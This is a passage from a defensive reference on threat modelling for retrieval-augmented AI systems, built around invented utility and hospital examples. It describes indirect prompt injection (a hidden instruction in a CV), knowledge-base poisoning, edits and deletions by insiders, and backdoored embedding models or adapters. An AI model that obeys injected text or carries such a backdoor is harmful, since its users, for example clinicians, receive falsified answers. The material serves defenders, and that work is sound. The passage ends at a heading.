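# Threat Modelling for Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems: Outsiders, Insiders and Supply-Chain Compromise

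## Retrieval-augmented systems and the parts of a threat model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved when each question is asked. Without retrieval, a model has only what it learned in training, which does not include a company's private files or anything written after training ended. If asked about either, it may produce a fluent but false answer, known as a hallucination. A RAG system searches for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The operator can then update the system by replacing a document instead of retraining the model. Organisations use RAG in healthcare, online retail and internal document management.

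That convenience creates the security problem, because anyone who can replace a document can change the answers. So can anyone who can change the models that search the documents and write the answers. Defenders start with a threat model, which states what they want to protect, who might attack it, what access and aims the attacker has, and what assumptions the defenders make. Writing one for a RAG system requires some knowledge of how the system gets from a question to an answer.

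### One question, from document to answer

In an invented example, a water utility runs an assistant over its maintenance manuals, and a technician asks it how long a pump must cool before she opens the casing.

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) separates an offline phase, in which the system indexes documents before anyone asks a question, from an online phase, in which it answers. In the offline phase, software splits each document into searchable passages, usually called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the developer guide to a commercial retrieval service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. At those settings, nearly every word of a document appears in two chunks, so changing a single sentence usually alters two chunks.

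An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so software can find similar texts by comparing them. The system stores the embeddings in an index, together with metadata such as a file's name, date or region. The documents, their metadata and the index make up the knowledge base.

When the technician submits her question, the system embeds that too, and the retriever compares it with the stored chunks. A common measure is cosine similarity. Writing E for the embedding model, q for the question and d for a chunk:

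`sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)`

The value approaches 1 as the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. OpenAI gives the example of a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap with the question but 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on meaning. In the same way, a line in the pump manual about letting the unit stand for forty minutes after shutdown can reach the technician even though it never mentions cooling. The formula does not measure whether a passage is true, current, or written by someone entitled to write it.

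The retriever passes on the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. OpenAI's service returns ten results by default and allows up to fifty. Real products also do more than the formula suggests. OpenAI describes a file-search tool that rewrites the question, breaks complex questions into several searches, runs keyword and semantic searches in parallel, and reranks the results. By default, it then adds at most twenty chunks to the model's context. Operators can also filter by metadata, and in OpenAI's service the filter runs before the semantic search. A manual with the wrong date or region in its metadata can therefore drop out of the search even though its text is unchanged.

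Next, the system assembles the prompt. Palanisamy and colleagues treat this as a separate stage because space is limited, and the answer can be affected by how passages are ordered, how long ones are cut and which ones displace others. With k fixed, each passage included takes the place of another. The generator, a language model, then writes its answer using the question, the passages and what it learned in training.

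Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give a compact notation for all this. D is the knowledge base, R the retriever and G the generator. For a question q, the retrieved set D_q and the answer y are:

`D_q = R(q, D)`

`y = G(q, D_q)`

Substituting one line into the other gives y = G(q, R(q, D)). The technician supplies only q. D depends on whoever writes, loads and labels the manuals, while R and G often come from outside companies that trained the models. These three letters are enough to show where an answer can go wrong, though other authors divide the pipeline into more parts. A map of a particular system must also include what the notation leaves out, which is the developer's own instructions, any memory of earlier conversations and any connected tools.

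### What a threat model has to state

Security engineers have an established vocabulary for risk. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) adopts it from the international standards ISO/IEC 27000 and 27005. An asset is something of value. A risk is the combined effect of a threat that exploits a vulnerability and so damages an asset. A threat model applies these general terms to one system, and it needs six entries to do so.

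| Part | What to write down | Invented example: the pump assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the operator wants to protect | Correct safety instructions; personnel files in the same store |
| Adversary | Who might attack | A maintenance planner with a grievance |
| Access | What the adversary can query, read or change | Can edit any manual in the shared folder; cannot change either model |
| Knowledge | What the adversary knows about the system | Knows that the assistant indexes the folder every night; does not know which embedding model it uses |
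| Goal | The result the adversary wants | Technicians receive a dangerously short cooling time |
| Assumptions | What the defender takes as given | Both models are as their developers released them; the log of edits is intact |

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it, though the two are easily confused. The taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes knowledge as a range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything down to the model's weights, to black-box, where the attacker knows next to nothing about the internals. The planner in the table may not know what a retriever is but can still rewrite a manual. A researcher who has downloaded the same public embedding model may know R in every detail but be unable to change D.

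People tend to leave out the last row of the table, but a later reader can't tell an unwritten assumption from a tested fact. If the utility's engineers never examined the models they downloaded, the threat model should list the models' integrity as an assumption so that nobody thinks they were checked.

For the goal, security work has long used three properties, any of which an adversary may set out to break.

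**Confidentiality** means that the system discloses protected information only to people entitled to it. Arzanipour and colleagues describe someone who questions a hospital's assistant to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient. Confirming that the record exists may be enough, even if the assistant never prints it. In another of their examples, an assistant answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details of an identifiable patient, though the person asking may not have been looking for them.

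**Integrity** means that the system's answers serve its intended purpose and not an adversary's. Suppose the planner changes forty minutes to four. The retriever finds the right passage, the generator reports it accurately, and the technician opens a hot pump. Comparing the answer with its source would not reveal the change, because the two agree.

**Availability** means that legitimate users get answers when they need them. A server outage prevents this, but a RAG system can also fail to answer while its servers run normally. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as an availability attack if it makes a system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. At the utility, someone might relabel the current manuals as archived, so that a filter skips them and the assistant replies that it has no information.

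NIST lists a fourth attacker goal for generative systems, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on a system's output. An operator who depends on such restrictions can write them into the threat model as integrity requirements. Any of these failures can do more damage if software acts on the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a wrong or leaked answer can escalate into an unsafe action.

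### Outsiders, insiders and compromised suppliers

An **outsider** is an adversary with no authorised access beyond that of an ordinary user or a member of the public. In some systems, an outsider can only ask questions. But if the assistant also indexes public web pages, customer reviews or incoming email, an outsider can contribute to D without breaking into anything.

An **insider** is a person or automated account whose authorised access is misused by the holder or by someone who has stolen it. This differs slightly from the standard definition. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and it includes careless and accidental harm as well as malicious harm. A planner who mistypes the cooling time does the same damage as one who falsifies it, but the mistake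 has no adversary whose goal and knowledge a threat model could describe. It belongs in the utility's risk register, though a record of edits may help to catch it.

Including automated accounts goes beyond CISA's wording, which refers to persons. CISA updated its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. In the same article, Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, argues that insider threats now include machine accounts and AI agents inside an enterprise. This wider definition is more useful for RAG. A service account may copy files into the index every night with nobody watching, and an altered manual has the same effect on the answer whether it was saved by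 the planner, by a thief with the planner's password, or by an attacker using that service account.

A **supply-chain compromise** is tampering with a model, dataset, software package or tool before or while the deploying organisation obtains it from a supplier. NIST notes that AI systems have the dependencies of ordinary software as well as their own, including data collection, third-party models and plug-ins. The supplier may be a victim of the attack rather than its source.

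These categories partly overlap. CISA counts contractors and vendors as insider threats, since they often hold badges and passwords. For a defender, the cases differ in how the change arrives. A vendor's engineer who logs in to the utility's system and edits a manual is an insider, and the controls that matter are permissions and logs. If the same vendor delivers an embedding model that somebody altered before delivery, the utility's permissions will allow the installation and its logs will record it as normal. Research papers may also use "insider" differently. Arzanipour and colleagues use it to mean an adversary who can inspect the models' internals, whether or not that person can edit documents.

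### Why retrieved text is the critical boundary

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties that are trusted to different degrees. Nouyep and colleagues single out two in a RAG system, one where outside documents enter the store and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt.

Developers often filter the question, because a stranger may have typed it, but trust the documents, because they come from the organisation's own store. Yet both end up in the same prompt, which the model receives as one run of text. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

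*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the common comparison between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's data, so the database engine can never read the data as a command. A language model can't enforce this separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system beyond sending in a document. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the system will read, so that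 the model follows them as if its operator or user had given them. Developers can train models to favour genuine instructions and can mark which text is data, but David C regards these as ways to reduce the risk and doubts that anyone will remove it entirely.

Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not stop the pump manual with the false cooling time, because the manual contains no instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes three problems with retrieved text: its provenance is uncertain, meaning that the system often lacks a reliable record of where it came from; it sits in the context mixed with the developer's instructions; and systems often treat it as evidence even when it is stale or hostile. Separation would solve the second problem but would not make a false document less persuasive.

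A hostile document also lasts longer than a hostile question, which ordinarily affects only the conversation in which someone asks it. The document stays in the store, and the retriever can serve it to every later user whose question resembles it closely enough.

### What hostile questions leave untested

In many security tests of language-model systems, testers submit hundreds of hostile questions and check that the system neither leaks anything nor misbehaves. In the notation above, they vary q and hold D, R and G fixed. A clean result is evidence about G(q, R(q, D)) only for the questions they tried and the versions of D, R and G in place that day. It doesn't show how the system will answer an ordinary question after D changes, which may happen every night in a working deployment. According to Xu and colleagues, the central problem of the field is that an attacker need not touch the model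 or the prompt that the user sees.

Changes to R and G may also predate the test. *DisarmRAG* (2025) describes how an adversary could publish an altered embedding model and promote it as a version adapted to some language or profession. It adds that safetensors, a file format meant to keep executable code out of model files, does not protect against altered weights. For the generator, *RAGLeak* (2026) points to public repositories that offer add-on adapters for RAG models, and any of these adapters could carry hidden behaviour. The testers would then be examining a system that was already compromised, and could still pass it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so a list of hostile questions will expose it only if one of them happens to contain the trigger.

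Some attacks arrive as questions, especially those that try to extract protected documents, and questions are the right way to test for these. But of the 64 papers that Xu and colleagues class as mainly about an attack, only 16 concern the inference or extraction of protected knowledge, while 42 concern attacks that begin when malicious content enters the knowledge base, before retrieval. Most attacks in this literature therefore start from write access to D, which a test made only of questions never exercises. These counts show what researchers choose to study, which may differ considerably from what attackers do to working systems.

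## Mapping data sources, components and write access

A defender first finds out who could change the documents or anything else an answer depends on. To do this, the defender maps the path from every data source to the finished answer and marks the trust boundaries. For each component, the defender lists who can write to it, who supplies it and how anyone would notice a change. Write access includes adding, editing, deleting and relabelling.

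Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that threat modelling works only on the system as it operates, which may differ from the simplified version in the design documents. Permission records and configuration files are therefore better starting points than an organisation chart. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) suggests working out the design from source code and other technical artefacts if no diagram exists.

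### Four questions, applied to a hospital

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions. A map of the system answers the first, "What are we working on?" The second is "What can go wrong?" and the third is "What are we going to do about it?" For the last, "Did we do a good job?", the team reviews its own work.

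Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps attention on the parts a team is changing now, where changes are easiest to make. He expects each team to model its own part and, ideally, to compare findings with the others. He is wary of ever-wider views of a system because analysts can act on less of what they find.

That advice needs some adjustment for RAG. If pharmacists write the documents, engineers run the index and an outside company hosts the generator, no group can see from its own part alone how an altered document becomes a wrong answer. The smallest unit worth mapping is therefore the complete path from a document's author to the person who reads the answer. The four questions also don't require a list of who has write access, so a team could answer the first with just a diagram of its servers.

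The hospital assistant used from here on is invented, including its staff and all its numbers. It answers clinicians' questions about drugs and treatment from a knowledge base of 12,000 documents:

- 9,000 licensed guidelines and drug monographs (reference entries on single drugs), which a vendor supplies and a synchronisation account copies into the store every night;
- 2,500 local protocols, which 40 staff can edit;
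- 500 pharmacy notices about shortages, recalls and changed doses, which 6 pharmacists can edit.

The hospital's engineers downloaded the embedding model from a public repository. The retriever passes the top 5 passages to a generator that an outside company hosts. Each prompt also contains the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the hospital's developers. When a clinician asks about a particular patient, the assistant reads that patient's notes. These notes are separate from the 12,000 documents and don't count towards the five passages. The assistant can also call a drug-interaction tool, which checks whether two medicines are safe together.

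### Drawing the data flow

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft, describe the usual form of the map, the data-flow diagram. Besides trust boundaries, it has four kinds of element. Interactors are the people and outside services at the edges of the system, processes are running programs, data stores hold information, and data flows carry it. A first attempt at the hospital's diagram, written as text, might look like this, with an arrow for each flow and a double bar for each trust boundary:

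```
content vendor || sync account -> licensed documents -> indexer
40 staff || document editor -> local protocols -> indexer
6 pharmacists || document editor -> pharmacy notices -> indexer
indexer -> index -> retriever -> top 5 passages || prompt
clinician || question -> retriever
clinician || question -> prompt
clinical staff || patient notes || prompt
system prompt -> prompt
drug-interaction tool || prompt
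prompt || hosted generator || answer -> clinician
```

There is a trust boundary between the top 5 passages and the prompt. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) defines a trust boundary as the change in security assumptions between two domains, as distinct from the interface where they meet, and the assumptions change here because dozens of people can edit the passages. The boundary is easy to overlook because both sides are on the hospital's own servers and no login separates them.

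Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, say the notation of data-flow diagrams is simple enough for people with no software background to join in. This helps in a hospital, where the pharmacists know which notices matter and the engineers probably don't. But because the notation is so simple, it also leaves things out. Sion and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish data that a program treats as data from data it treats as code. In the hospital's diagram, the arrow from the passages to the prompt looks the same whether a passage contains a dose or an instruction aimed at the model. The modeller can partly fix this by marking every arrow into the prompt as text the generator may treat as instructions.

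### What STRIDE finds and misses

STRIDE is a checklist for answering Shostack's second question. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (plausibly denying one's own action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one was not granted). Hernan and colleagues match these threats to the diagram's elements. Data flows and data stores are subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, interactors to spoofing and repudiation, and processes to all six. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets out the remaining steps, which are to rate each threat's impact and likelihood, plan countermeasures, and record the residual risk of each threat the organisation accepts.

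A pharmacy notice passes from a pharmacist through the document editor, the store of notices and the indexer to the index. That path has one interactor, two processes, two stores and four flows, so the checklist produces 2 + 12 + 6 + 12 = 32 threats before the analysis reaches the retriever. Many will be trivial. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* gets at least 18 threats from a tiny diagram and concedes that many or most of them aren't meaningful. But the checklist also leads to questions that people might not think to ask. Under repudiation, an analyst would check whether the six pharmacists share a login, since any of them could then deny an edit. Under denial of service, the analyst would ask who could make a notice disappear from the index.

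For a RAG system, the more serious omission is that STRIDE's categories don't specify who the actor is or whether the action was authorised, which *TRACE* (2026) lists among the framework's known weaknesses. "Tampering with the notices" covers both a burglar and a pharmacist, though the pharmacist is authorised to open the file. Hernan and colleagues remind readers that attackers may be insiders who need the database for their jobs, but the reminder is in the text of the article, so someone working from the checklist alone won't see it.

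STRIDE can also miss threats that arise only when components interact. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports this caveat from a study that applied the method to a test system for power-grid measurement. In RAG, such a threat can arise because passages compete for places in the top 5. If a department uploads several long protocols about one drug and their passages fill all five places, the pharmacy's recall notice doesn't reach the generator, even though nobody has altered the notice and every component is working as designed. An analyst who checks the elements one at a time has no reason to look for this.

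### The write-access table

The write-access table supplies the names that the diagram and the checklist lack. The hospital's version shows how things stand today, gaps included.

| Component | Who can write to it | Who supplies it | How anyone would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 licensed guidelines and monographs | The vendor's editors, through the synchronisation account; anyone holding that account's password | Content vendor | The vendor sends release notes, but nobody compares them with the files |
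| 2,500 local protocols | 40 staff | Hospital departments | The store keeps old versions; nobody looks at them unless someone complains |
| 500 pharmacy notices | 6 pharmacists | Hospital pharmacy | The store keeps old versions; colleagues read new notices but seldom reread old ones |
| Permission labels | 3 label owners in the records office | Hospital | No alert; a clinician might miss a document that used to appear |
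| Index | 2 index administrators; the indexer's own account | Database company | Only by rebuilding the index from the source files and comparing, which nobody has done |
| System prompt | 4 developers | Hospital | Version history, unless a developer edits the live copy |
| Patient notes | Clinical staff; an AI scribe that drafts notes from recorded consultations | Hospital; scribe company | The audit log names the account that saved a note, but not who composed the wording |
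| Embedding model | 2 engineers who install it | Holder of a public repository account | Comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one on record |
| Hosted generator | Hosting company | Hosting company | The company's version notices; repeating a fixed set of questions |
| Drug-interaction tool | Tool company; the 2 engineers who configure it | Tool company | Checking its answers against a list of known interactions |

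The 40 staff and 6 pharmacists who can change the assistant's documents control a quarter of the knowledge base between them. The synchronisation account, which people would probably forget to list, writes the other three-quarters. It needs access only to the licensed folder, but if an engineer gave it access to the whole store to save time, anyone who steals its password can also rewrite the local protocols.

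Index administrators can alter the stored text of a chunk, or delete its embedding, without changing the original document. A suspicious clinician who opened the source file would find it correct. Label owners can also control what people see, because the hospital's retriever applies permission labels before it searches. Moving a recall notice to a label that ward nurses can't read removes it from their answers. Mistakenly giving a restricted document a label they can read would expose it to them.

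A developer who edits the system prompt affects every answer. One added line telling the generator to prefer local protocols to pharmacy notices would weaken all 500 notices, and the document store would have no record of the change.

The AI scribe is the newest of these writers and the hardest to classify. If it transcribes a dose incorrectly and the doctor signs the note without catching the error, the assistant may later use that generated note as evidence and present the dose as part of the patient's history. Someone could also introduce a deliberate falsehood this way by saying it during the consultation. Microsoft (2026) lists memory states, retrieved data, model updates and external interfaces among the entry points for unsafe input. Clinical notes that software writes and later reads are a kind of memory, even if the hospital files them under medical records.

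The last column is the hardest to fill in well, and little research helps with it. Of the 56 papers that Xu and colleagues class as mainly about a defence, only 4 deal chiefly with the integrity, provenance and repair of the knowledge base. The hospital will mostly have to rely on ordinary tools such as version histories and access logs, and someone will need time to read them.

### Suppliers and their suppliers

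A system's outside suppliers need a separate inventory, since threat-modelling methods designed for AI may not produce one. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of language models. They compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications from the security foundation OWASP. All three methods found data and model poisoning, and two found prompt injection. None found system prompt leakage or a supply-chain threat, although the company rents its models from an outside provider.

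The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which findings matched which risk. They also marked weaknesses in vectors and embeddings as not applicable, so the study can't show how the methods would handle a retriever. But they plausibly explain the gap in supply-chain threats by pointing out that none of the three methods has catalogue entries or diagram symbols for things like third-party libraries.

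The hospital's inventory goes one step further back than its contracts do.

| Item | Direct supplier | Further back | What the hospital has on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed documents | Content vendor | Medical societies; a drug-data publisher | Date and release number of each delivery |
| Embedding model | Holder of a repository account | The laboratory that trained the original model; whoever collected the data for adapting it | Exact version and hash |
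| Hosted generator | Hosting company | The model's developer; a cloud provider | Model version; notice period for changes |
| Drug-interaction tool | Tool company | The same drug-data publisher | Tool version, but not the date of its data |
| AI scribe | Scribe company | Unknown | Contract only |
| Index software | Database company | Authors of open-source packages | List of packages |

Writing "unknown" in a cell is useful because it shows the hospital what to ask the scribe company. Leaving the cell blank could suggest that there is nothing to ask.

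### How a reviewer can spot a faulty map

Many maps begin or end at the vector database, the software that holds the embeddings. Nouyep and colleagues divide a RAG system into eleven modules and treat preprocessing and vector indexing as internal steps with no attack surface of their own, though an attacker may reach them through documents further upstream. This is reasonable if the adversary is an outsider who submits a file, but it omits the two index administrators, who could attack the index without submitting one.

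Hernan and colleagues give a rule that exposes this fault: every data store should have a person who writes to it or reads from it, because data has to come from somewhere. The hospital's first diagram breaks this rule twice, because it shows no person writing to the index or the system prompt. A reviewer can also take one sentence from a real answer and trace it back until every branch ends in a named person or company. Counting the arrows into the prompt catches maps that leave out some of its inputs. The hospital has five arrows, for the question, the passages, the patient notes, the system prompt and the tool's results, and only the passages come through the database.

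Another common mistake is to assume that anything internal can be trusted. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries and assumes that flows inside each boundary are secure because the parties trust one another. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5, giving 1 to attacks that require insider access, and multiplies this by an impact score out of 5. An insider attack that threatens patients' lives can therefore score no more than 5 out of 25, the same as an almost certain event that harms nobody.

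Ward and Harguess instead emphasise the insider's advantage. In their account of a poisoning attack, an insider can skip five preliminary steps that an outsider must work through, such as reconnaissance and finding out how the system works. Both views are judgements rather than measurements, and both can be right, because insiders may rarely attack but meet little resistance when they do. Neither view justifies leaving the flows inside a boundary unexamined. Hernan and colleagues would spend more effort on exposed flows but still check the inner ones, partly because circumstances change.

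A boundary line can mean several things. Sion and colleagues found modellers using it to mark a difference in privilege, a place the attacker supposedly can't reach, or machines that share a network. An engineer may write "internal" to record which network a server is on, and a later reader may take it to mean that the staff can be trusted. Wherever the word appears, a reviewer should ask which people and accounts it covers and what each of them can change. If nobody knows, the trust is an assumption and should be recorded as one in the relevant row of the threat model.

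To find missing suppliers, a reviewer can take the last company named in each row of the inventory and ask where it gets its models or data. The chain has no natural end, so the hospital must decide where to stop and record that decision. Tracing even one more supplier can show that a safeguard is weaker than it seemed. The hospital's monographs and its drug-interaction tool come from different companies, but both companies buy from the same drug-data publisher. If a clinician checked the monographs against the tool, an error from the publisher would appear in both, and the check would seem to confirm it.

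## Choosing adversaries and an attack taxonomy

Once the hospital has its map and its write-access table, it must decide which of the people and companies on them to treat as adversaries. A published taxonomy can help the team find kinds of attack it has overlooked. Taxonomies written for RAG mostly sort attacks by location. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides them into attacks on the construction of the vector database, on the retriever and on the generator. But the location of a change often doesn't show who made it, and the controls for a dishonest employee differ from those for a stranger or a supplier.

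Two invented cases at the hospital can help test a taxonomy. In one, a pharmacist falsifies a dose in one of the 500 pharmacy notices. In the other, somebody alters the embedding model in the public repository before the hospital's engineers download it. A suitable taxonomy should cover both cases and distinguish the pharmacist from an outsider who plants a false document.

### Adversaries sorted by what they can see

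Arzanipour and colleagues sort adversaries by model access and by knowledge. A black-box adversary can only submit questions and read the answers. A white-box adversary has full or partial access to the internals, such as the retriever's weights, the document embeddings or the generator's parameters. On the second scale, a normal adversary starts with no access to the training data or the documents, while an informed one already knows some of them, perhaps from a leak. The two scales give four adversaries:

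| | Normal | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| White-box | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

The pharmacist knows the notices well but can't inspect either model, so she is an Aware Observer. The name doesn't suit someone who can rewrite them, but neither scale records write access. The two engineers who install the embedding model count as insiders, although neither can edit a notice. Even members of the public can count as insiders. The hospital's embedding model is public, so anyone who learns which one it uses can download the retriever's weights and gain partial white-box access.

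The altered embedding model fits Arzanipour and colleagues' scheme no better. Whoever altered it has white-box access, but they define poisoning as an attack that leaves the retriever and generator unchanged, and their other two attacks only extract information. The scheme works best for those two. For example, how well someone can guess whether a patient's record is in the store depends largely on what they can see and what they already know.

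### A wider definition of poisoning

Knowledge-base poisoning means changing the knowledge base so that the system gives answers an adversary wants. Arzanipour and colleagues write D_poi for a set of documents that the adversary has crafted, and define the poisoned knowledge base as:

`D' = D ∪ D_poi`

For a chosen question q\*, the attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of the crafted documents:

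`R(q*, D') ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅`

This describes an outsider who adds documents to the store, but not the pharmacist, because a union never removes anything. If she added a second notice with the false dose, the true one would stay in the store. Both could reach the top 5, where the generator or the clinician might detect the conflict. If she edits the original notice instead, the true dose disappears from it and the conflict may never arise.

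Deletion is a worse problem for the definition. If she deletes a recall notice and adds nothing, D_poi is empty, so the retriever can't return anything from it. The attack then counts as a failure, even though the assistant has stopped warning clinicians about the drug.

A wider form covers all of these changes:

`D' = (D \ D_removed) ∪ D_added`

The backslash means "without". The formula is this reference's own extension of the definition by Arzanipour and colleagues, and it reduces to theirs when D_removed is empty. If D_added is empty, the formula describes a deletion. An in-place edit, which alters a document already in the knowledge base, removes one version and adds another.

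Two conventions extend it to the other kinds of write access at the hospital. First, each member of D is a document together with its metadata, so moving a recall notice to a restricted label counts as an edit. Second, D is whatever the retriever searches, so an index administrator who rewrites a stored chunk changes D even if the source file stays the same.

A nightly count of documents would miss the pharmacist's change, because an in-place edit leaves the total in the hospital's store at 12,000. Planting five documents would raise it to 12,005, and deleting one would lower it to 11,999.

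The test for success must also change, because a deletion leaves no crafted document for the retriever to return. A suitable test, also part of this extension, compares the answers before and after the attack. The attack succeeds if G(q\*, R(q\*, D')) meets the adversary's goal and G(q\*, R(q\*, D)) does not. This test is stricter in one respect, since a planted document that reaches the prompt but doesn't affect the answer no longer counts as a success. A generator may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester would repeat the comparison and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the goal under stated conditions.

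### Attacks sorted by where they act

The survey by Xu and colleagues uses a scheme called SLOT, for surface, layer, objective and target. The surface is the point where an attack first acts:

- S1, the content of the knowledge base before retrieval;
- S2, the retrieval step;
- S3, the retrieved text once it is in the prompt;
- S4, the extraction of protected knowledge.

Four defence layers, L1 to L4, mirror these surfaces. The objective is integrity (O1), availability (O2) or confidentiality (O3). For the target, T1 means the attacker knows the exact questions or records in advance, and T2 means the attacker wants to affect many questions or records not known in advance. *PoisonedRAG*, which adds passages to change the answers to known questions, is labelled S1/O1/T1.

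The pharmacist would be S1/O1/T2, because she knows which drug clinicians will ask about but not how they will word their questions. An outsider who planted a false document about the same drug would get the same label, because the taxonomy does not classify attacks by the attacker's access. Xu and colleagues want researchers to report access as a condition of the test, on a separate card that also records details such as the attacker's knowledge and budget and the system's configuration.

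Even so, the target label is worth using. Of the survey's 64 attack papers, 31 are T2, compared with only 2 of its 56 defence papers. Nearly all the published defences therefore address an attacker who knows the questions in advance, and their results may not carry over to the pharmacist.

Xu and colleagues' survey splits attacks involving compromised suppliers across several categories. It puts one attack that tampers with a retriever during fine-tuning under S1, another that relies on a compromised retriever under S2, and a compromised generator that leaks retrieved references under S4. It excludes any attack that is confined to a model's parameters and doesn't use the retrieval path. If the hospital's hosted generator misstated doses regardless of what the retrieved passages contained, the hospital would have a serious supply-chain problem with no SLOT label.

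### The general lists: OWASP, NIST and ATLAS

OWASP's list covers every kind of application built on language models, and security teams use it as a checklist. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The other five, in order, are unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling.

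The altered embedding model belongs under supply chain, though a reader could reasonably file it under data and model poisoning. There is no entry specifically for the pharmacist. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, lists both insiders and unverified data providers as possible sources of poisoned data. An analyst could therefore put both cases under one heading and miss the difference between them.

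A high rank doesn't mean a high incident count, although OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post from a security vendor, prompt injection stayed in first place despite low incident counts, mainly because of a "defense effect", the list's own term. The hospital therefore can't read supply chain's fourth place as an estimate of its own risk. It should also record the edition whenever it cites an entry by number, because number eight, for example, was vector and embedding weaknesses in 2025 and is now hidden context exposure.

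NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which supplied the range of attacker knowledge used earlier, also classes attackers by their capabilities. The pharmacist's write access is one such capability, and NIST's discussion of third-party models covers the altered embedding model. Of the general schemes, this one comes closest to passing the test, but it covers all of machine learning, so the defender still has to work out which RAG component each category concerns. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) is similarly broad. It treats RAG as one of several uses of language models, and counts the provenance of data and the choice of software libraries among the design decisions that affect security.

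MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against machine-learning systems. Nouyep and colleagues point out that it doesn't model the stages of a RAG pipeline or show which techniques apply to a given deployment. ATLAS describes actions, so the hospital could use it to record the pharmacist's case as a series of steps but would have to add that an employee took them. It is more useful for setting out the steps of an attack in order than for deciding which attackers to worry about. OWASP says its new edition includes mappings to both ATLAS and NIST, which should save teams some work in moving between the three.

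### From surface to impact

The most detailed scheme for RAG is the meta-model by Nouyep and colleagues, which sets out the kinds of thing a model may contain and how they connect. A RAG system exposes surfaces, which enable attacks. An attack exploits a weakness and generates a risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Mitigations connect to both risks and weaknesses, because some only reduce a risk while others also repair the weakness behind it.

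Nouyep and colleagues filled this structure with 8 surfaces, 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 mitigations from 43 publications. In one of their chains, the surface where documents enter enables corpus poisoning. This attack exploits CWE-345, listed in a public catalogue of software weaknesses as "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity", and generates risk R8, a loss of integrity. They link 11 mitigations to that risk.

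Of the 16 poisoning attacks, 14 map to CWE-345 alone. Nouyep and colleagues admit that this mapping is coarse and attribute that to CWE's limited coverage of machine learning. CWE-345 fits the pharmacist's case especially badly because her notice is authentic. She was authorised to write it and used the proper editor, so verifying who wrote it would not remove the false dose.

The counts also reflect what researchers have written about. Of the 43 publications, 31 concern attacks and 9 concern defences. Only 1 of the 41 risks concerns availability alone, which is thin coverage for a hospital that could lose a recall notice. One person did the coding. The catalogue treats each attack separately, so it leaves out chains of attacks, such as stealing a password and then editing a protocol. A team should use the catalogue to find risks it had missed, but should not assume that a risk is absent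 because the catalogue doesn't list it.

### Running the filter on the hospital

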